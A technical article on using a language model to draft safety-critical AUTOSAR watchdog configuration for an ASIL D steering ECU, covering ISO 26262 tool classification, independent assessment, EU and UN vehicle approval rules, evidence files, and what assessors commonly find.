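Qt Group's *A Path Towards Audit Readiness* announces the Coco certificate, and Automotive World's *TÜV certified Qorix is one of the few providers* reports Qorix's. The Qorix tools come closest to the steering project because engineers use them to configure and validate safety-related software. But they belong to the other AUTOSAR platform, and their ASIL B limit is too low for unintended steering. TÜV Rheinland combines its audits with those under ISO 26262, so a company could truthfully advertise "AI" and "ISO 26262" together even if no AI tool was used in development.

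The TÜV companies also have a joint AI certification programme, which moved from pilot to regular operation in November 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. A supplier would have to check whether a certificate from this programme addresses clause 11.

None of these is a certificate for a generative AI tool under ISO 26262, although a vendor may hold one without publicising it. If a vendor offers one, the supplier should find out whether it covers the language model or only the conventional software around it. A certificate for the model would need to identify the exact version and settings, the permitted kinds of input and the trials that support the result. An entry such as "version 5 or higher" may be reasonable for a compiler whose vendor documents every change, but for a language model it could include a later model that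 nobody has tested on any watchdog configuration.

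## Putting the evidence before an assessor

Before an ASIL D steering ECU goes into production, an independent assessor has to judge whether the supplier's safety argument is sound. Nobody can explain how a language model arrived at a minimum margin of 1, so the evidence has to show why 1 is right. It also has to show that the finished ECU contains the value people checked.

### Reviews, audits and assessments

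Part 2 of ISO 26262 contains the rules for the three confirmation measures, the first of which is the review of individual work products. ISO (2022), a comparison of the rules for cars and motorcycles, lists reviews of the hazard analysis, safety plan, functional and technical safety concepts, test strategy and safety analyses, among others. The safety case, which contains the argument that the product is safe, must also be reviewed.

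Under a note in that list, the safety plan includes changes to the safety activities "due to the use of software tools". If a supplier uses a language model, the reviewer of the plan should therefore see how the supplier classified it. The reviewer may miss the classification if it is in a separate document that the plan never mentions.

42HOW's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, an article on electronic parking brakes, says that a functional safety auditor compares the work with the safety plan and the company's own rules, and checks the reasons for any activity the team changed or left out. In the steering project, an auditor could ask for proof that the engineer calculated the margin before opening the model's draft.

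A functional safety assessor can't rely on the reviews and audit alone, but also has to understand the technical solution and judge whether it works. Kugler Maag Cie, a firm that carries out assessments, explains in *Assessment of functional safety according to ISO 26262:2018* that ASIL C and D products need a positive assessment report for every release for production. The standard only recommends an assessment for ASIL B and doesn't require one for ASIL A.

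The standard has four levels of independence:

| Level | Who carries out the measure | ASIL at which it applies to the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | A different person from the author, if the company follows the recommendation to carry it out | B |
| I1 | A different person from the author | None, but it applies to some confirmation reviews |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct superior | C |
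| I3 | Someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority | D |

The steering supplier therefore needs an assessor from another department or another company. The definitions refer to a person, so a second language model can't take this role, even if it was trained independently. Kugler Maag Cie notes that the assessor may be supported by assistants who are not independent. An assessor could presumably use a language model in the same way, but would remain solely responsible for the result.

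Nobody may give the assessor instructions, and Kugler Maag Cie adds that payment must not depend on a positive report. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular qualification for assessors. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, reports that companies rely on experience and reputation instead. A supplier that used an AI tool to draft its configuration should ask whether the assessor has evaluated such a tool before.

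The supplier should also raise the subject with the assessor early. Kugler Maag Cie recommends that suppliers arrange a first interim assessment once they have a safety plan, a second after the safety concept and a third when the ECUs are in pre-series vehicles. If the assessor rejects the supplier's argument for TCL1 at the first assessment, the supplier can still add a checker. If the rejection comes shortly before production, the supplier might have to recheck every configuration that the model drafted.

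In the final report, the assessor recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. Acceptance means that the project meets the standard's objectives without reservation. Conditional acceptance means that the assessor considers the product safe under stated conditions, for example that the supplier does not enable a watchdog mode it hasn't tested yet. Rejection means that the assessor isn't convinced, perhaps because nobody can show where the expected watchdog values came from. The supplier then has to correct the problem and repeat the assessment.

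An assessor may accept the evidence in full without having recalculated the minimum margin. Kugler Maag Cie stresses that assessors are not specialists in the product and can't check it as thoroughly as the project's own reviews and tests should. The supplier's checks therefore have to be good enough before the assessor arrives.

### Three things that people call certification

A salesperson, an engineer and a lawyer may all call a product "certified" and mean different things.

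| | Tool or component certificate | Functional safety assessment | Vehicle type approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A tool or component, for stated uses | The vehicle system, or a supplier's contribution to it | A type of vehicle, or a system such as its steering |
| Who decides | A certification body | An independent assessor | A government approval authority |
| Basis | Usually the relevant parts of ISO 26262 | The objectives of ISO 26262 | Vehicle law |
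| Result | A certificate | A report with a recommendation | Permission to sell vehicles of that type |

Part of the confusion arises because the TÜV companies work in all three areas. A supplier could receive a tool certificate, an assessment report and an approval test report from the same group, and none of these documents would replace the others.

The documents' terminology is also confusing. Kugler Maag Cie says that an assessment report is not a safety certificate for a product, yet its list of useful templates for assessors includes a "certificate template". Similarly, exida explains that development tools do not receive an ASIL, so "ASIL D" on a tool's certificate means only that the tool can be suitable for developing ASIL D products.

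According to ZVEI, vehicle approval does not require ISO 26262. The association says companies may still need to follow it because some contracts demand it, and because a court in a product liability case may ask whether the product matched the state of the art. It adds that, strictly speaking, only a judge can decide whether a particular company needed to follow the standard.

### What vehicle law asks about software

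*Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) sets the framework for approving vehicles in the European Union. A carmaker applies to the approval authority of one member state, and the approval is valid in the others. The authority designates technical services, which are testing organisations such as the TÜV companies, to carry out tests and inspections. The services report to the authority, which makes the decision.

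Many of the technical requirements come from UN regulations, which countries negotiate under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Several of these regulations have an annex on complex electronic control systems. UNECE explains that the version for motorcycle brakes covers the design method and what the manufacturer must disclose to the technical service, including how the system behaves when something fails. The annex sets no performance criteria for the system.

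UN Regulation 79, on steering, has similar rules, so the steering's reaction to a stopped torque runnable could come up in the approval as well as in the safety assessment. UNECE's *UN R79* (2019) proposed requiring manufacturers to declare disabled functions that they intend to use on production vehicles, so that the technical service can assess them. In an AUTOSAR project, a single configuration switch may enable or disable such a function, so the carmaker needs to know if an agent can edit that switch.

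UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which entered into force on January 22, 2021, requires carmakers to have a software update management system. According to slides by Intecs Solutions (2021), the approval authority assesses this system and issues a certificate for at most three years, which it can extend for another three. The regulation also covers updates that a workshop installs by cable. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, names ISO 24089 as the closest voluntary standard on its page *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Compliance with ISO 26262 alone is therefore not enough to meet the regulation.

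Carmakers identify the approved software with a number called an RXSWIN. According to itemis, they must be able to show at any time which software versions belong to the number, and must assess whether each update affects the approval. If it does, they have to apply for an extension or a new approval, as Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis describes. Zastrow also listed as an open problem that some national laws on vehicles already registered did not provide for such updates.

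The rules are still changing. UNECE's *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) would add provisions on software identification and updates to 13 regulations, including the one on steering. Manufacturers would have to give test reports to technical services, along with information on the hardware and software that affect performance. They could also apply for separate approvals for software in new vehicles and software in vehicles already registered.

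The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the road safety agency, NHTSA, does not approve designs before sale. NHTSA can test vehicles already on the market, investigate defects and order recalls. It has published research such as *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (2016), but no federal rule makes ISO 26262 compulsory.

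For the steering supplier, Europe and the United States differ mainly in when an outsider sees the evidence. A European technical service may ask about the reaction to a fault before the first car is sold. In the United States, an authority may not ask its first questions until years later, after drivers have complained. By then the provider may have withdrawn the language model and the engineers may have left, so the file may be the only record of why the supplier chose the values.

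### An evidence file for one watchdog configuration

The example below assumes that a language model drafted the settings for the torque supervision and that a conventional program inserted them into the ARXML file. The hardware watchdog assumed earlier, which took up to 30 milliseconds, left no reserve within the 150-millisecond limit. Here the supplier has chosen one that takes at most 25 milliseconds, which makes the worst case

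100 × (1 + 0) + 10 × (1 + 1) + 25 = 145 milliseconds.

In the last column, "demanded" means ISO 26262 requires the item in some form. "Inferred" means the standard doesn't mention the item, but the need for it follows from applying the general rules to a language model. The test result is made up.

| Item | Content | Claim it supports | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Reset within 150 ms, ASIL D, with a link to the safety goal | The limit comes from the hazard analysis | Demanded |
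| Value specification | Expected count 10, margins 1 and 1, window of 5 cycles, no tolerated failures, and the calculation above | The values meet the requirement | Demanded; calculating them before anyone sees the draft is inferred |
| Model version and settings | Exact version, temperature, software around the model | The supplier used the tool that it evaluated | Demanded for any tool; the choice of settings to record is inferred |
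| Prompt and context | Full prompt, with the version of every document that the model received | The team can trace a mistake to its source | Inferred |
| Model output | The unedited draft | The team knows which values a person changed | Inferred |
| Approved configuration | ARXML file, generated C file and executable, with their versions | All the other evidence refers to the same build | Demanded |
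| Checker reports | Results of the schema check, the project rules and the comparison with the C file, with the number of objects each rule checked | The generated code contains the specified values | Verification is demanded; the object counts are inferred |
| Reviewer's record | Name, date, file version, values compared, differences found | Someone other than the author compared the values | A record is demanded; this level of detail is inferred |
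| Test results | Runnable stopped after its ninth report in every relevant mode, slowest reset after 143 ms | The finished ECU meets the requirement | Testing is demanded; the choice of moment is inferred |
| Tool classification | TI2, TD1 and TCL1 for the listed values, with a check for each malfunction | The supplier would detect the model's errors | Demanded |
| Safety case entry | The argument that connects these items | The torque supervision does its job | Demanded |

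The required items are not optional just because there is no rule on language models. Part 2 (ISO, 2018) allows exceptions only if the company has properly tailored its safety activities or someone has evaluated its reasons for the exception.

The prompt is weak evidence, although people will probably discuss it most. A carefully written prompt doesn't make a margin of 1 correct, and neither does the model's explanation of its answer. The prompt becomes useful when something goes wrong. If an engineer discovers that the model confuses supervision cycles with milliseconds, the supplier can search the stored prompts and drafts for other configurations with the same mistake.

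The supplier also needs to store the draft itself, because it may not be able to run the same version of the model again.

An assessor can test the file by choosing one claim and asking for the evidence behind it. Suppose the claim is that the minimum margin is correct. The schema report can't support it, because a margin of 10 would also pass validation. The calculation supports it directly, and the test on the ECU confirms that the complete chain works. The calculation can't show that the executable contains the right margin, so for that claim the assessor has to look at the values read back from the build.

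The hardest claim to support is that nothing else in the configuration defeats the supervision. The file covers the dozen or so values the supplier has linked to the requirement. It doesn't show that the logging component's OS-Application is non-trusted, or that other modules don't modify the watchdog's data. For these points, the safety case has to refer to separate evidence on freedom from interference, and an assessor should ask for it even if every item in the table is in order.

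### When the model, the file or the car's software changes

A change in any of the files can invalidate older evidence, but repeating everything after every change would be wasteful, so the supplier first has to analyse what the change affects. The table shows this analysis for the three most likely changes in the steering project, assuming that the supplier relies on independent checks and has not qualified the model.

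| Activity | New model version, existing files unchanged | Regenerated file with a changed value | Over-the-air update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the tool's use again | Yes, before the next draft | Only if the tool or its use has changed | Only if the tool or its use has changed |
| Compare the values with the requirement | No | Yes | Yes, if the update affects anything they depend on |
| Read the values back from the build | No | Yes | Yes, from the program and data in the update |
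| Stop the torque runnable on an ECU | No | Yes | Yes, if the update could affect the reset |
| Update the safety case | Record the version when the model is next used | Yes | Yes |
| Check the effect on vehicle approval | No | Yes, if an approval already covers the software | Yes |

A new version of the model doesn't change the configuration already approved for a car, so that configuration's test results still apply. Before using the new version, the supplier has to update the tool evaluation and consider whether the model can make new kinds of errors. For example, it might rewrite comments or names that the old version left alone. If the checks cover these errors too, the use can remain TCL1. A supplier that had qualified the old version might instead have to repeat thousands of trials.

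A supplier that generates a file again should first compare the new version with the old one. The new ARXML file may contain the same values in a different order. If the generator then produces exactly the same C file, and the compiler and its options haven't changed, the test results for the old build remain good evidence. If a value has changed, the supplier must repeat the full sequence, starting with the calculation. The supplier must also repeat everything except the calculation if a new version of the generator produces a different C file from the same ARXML.

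A file can also become wrong without being changed. If an over-the-air update changes the torque runnable's period but not the expected count, every updated car could keep resetting its steering ECU. A search for changed watchdog files would miss the error. The supplier can catch it by following the recorded link from the runnable's period to the expected count, or by testing the new build.

Post-build values also make it possible for a car to receive the new program but keep the old watchdog data, for instance after an interrupted update. The supplier may have tested each version but never this combination. The update process therefore has to check that the program and the data match before the ECU runs them.

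The update also needs an assessment if it is a new release of the ASIL D steering software, but not necessarily a repeat of the whole process. Kugler Maag Cie considers a single final assessment sufficient when a project only calibrates an existing product for a new vehicle. If the functions change but the safety concept doesn't, it recommends one or two interim assessments plus a final one. According to 42HOW, ISO 26262 also lets companies combine reviews and audits with the assessment to handle comparable variants. A supplier with 30 similar watchdog configurations could present the shared rules once and then the differences.

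The carmaker has to decide whether the update affects the vehicle's approval. It can't do this if the supplier describes the change only as "watchdog configuration regenerated". The supplier should state which values changed and whether the steering now reacts differently to a fault.

### What assessors complain about

Assessors rarely publish figures on their findings, so their publications don't show which problem is most common. Consultancies and tool vendors, which have products or services to sell, also write about the subject. Their accounts still agree on several points.

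Kugler Maag Cie's main complaint is that companies often have serious trouble keeping versions consistent. Its assessors therefore check whether a confirmation review refers to the released safety case and whether the test results belong to the released software and calibration data. Drafting configurations with AI makes mismatches more likely, because a team can generate ten versions in an afternoon and test only one.

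*What auditors look for in an ISO 26262 safety case*, by the engineering consultancy LHP, describes three weaknesses in the argument itself. The first is a claim with no argument behind it, a gap hidden by a large amount of evidence. The second is sound evidence that supports a slightly different claim. The third is a safety case that nobody has updated since production started. LHP considers this the most expensive to correct late, because a team may need weeks to reconstruct the argument for an earlier version.

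On tool classification, Jama Software's *The Importance of ISO 26262 in Automotive Development* reports confusion about who sets a tool's confidence level. MathWorks lists five common pitfalls, including having no strategy for archiving project files and leaving a supplier's qualification kit unused.

| Finding | Reported by | How it could appear in the watchdog file |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the wrong version | Kugler Maag Cie, an assessor | The test used the model's third draft, but the release contains the fifth |
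| Evidence for a neighbouring claim | LHP, a consultancy | A schema report stands behind the claim that the margin is correct |
| A claim without an argument | LHP | The file calls the checks independent but doesn't explain why |
| A safety case that is out of date | LHP | An update changed the runnable's period, but the calculation still uses 10 ms |
| An ASIL used without context | Ward, head of functional safety at an engineering company | The supplier calls its AI assistant an "ASIL D tool" |
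| A vendor's TCL adopted without checking | Jama Software, a tool vendor | The vendor assumed a review that the supplier doesn't carry out |
| TCL1 understood as a mark of quality | Validas, a tool-qualification company | The supplier stops checking drafts because the model is "only TCL1" |
| No strategy for archiving | MathWorks, a tool vendor | The supplier has the approved file but no longer has the prompt or the draft |

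None of these findings is specific to AI, and an assessor could have made most of them about a configuration typed by hand. The last two are likely to cause more trouble with a language model, because the supplier may be unable to find out why a margin is wrong or to produce the same file again. An engineer who typed the wrong margin can often remember why, and a conventional generator will usually produce the same file from the same input.
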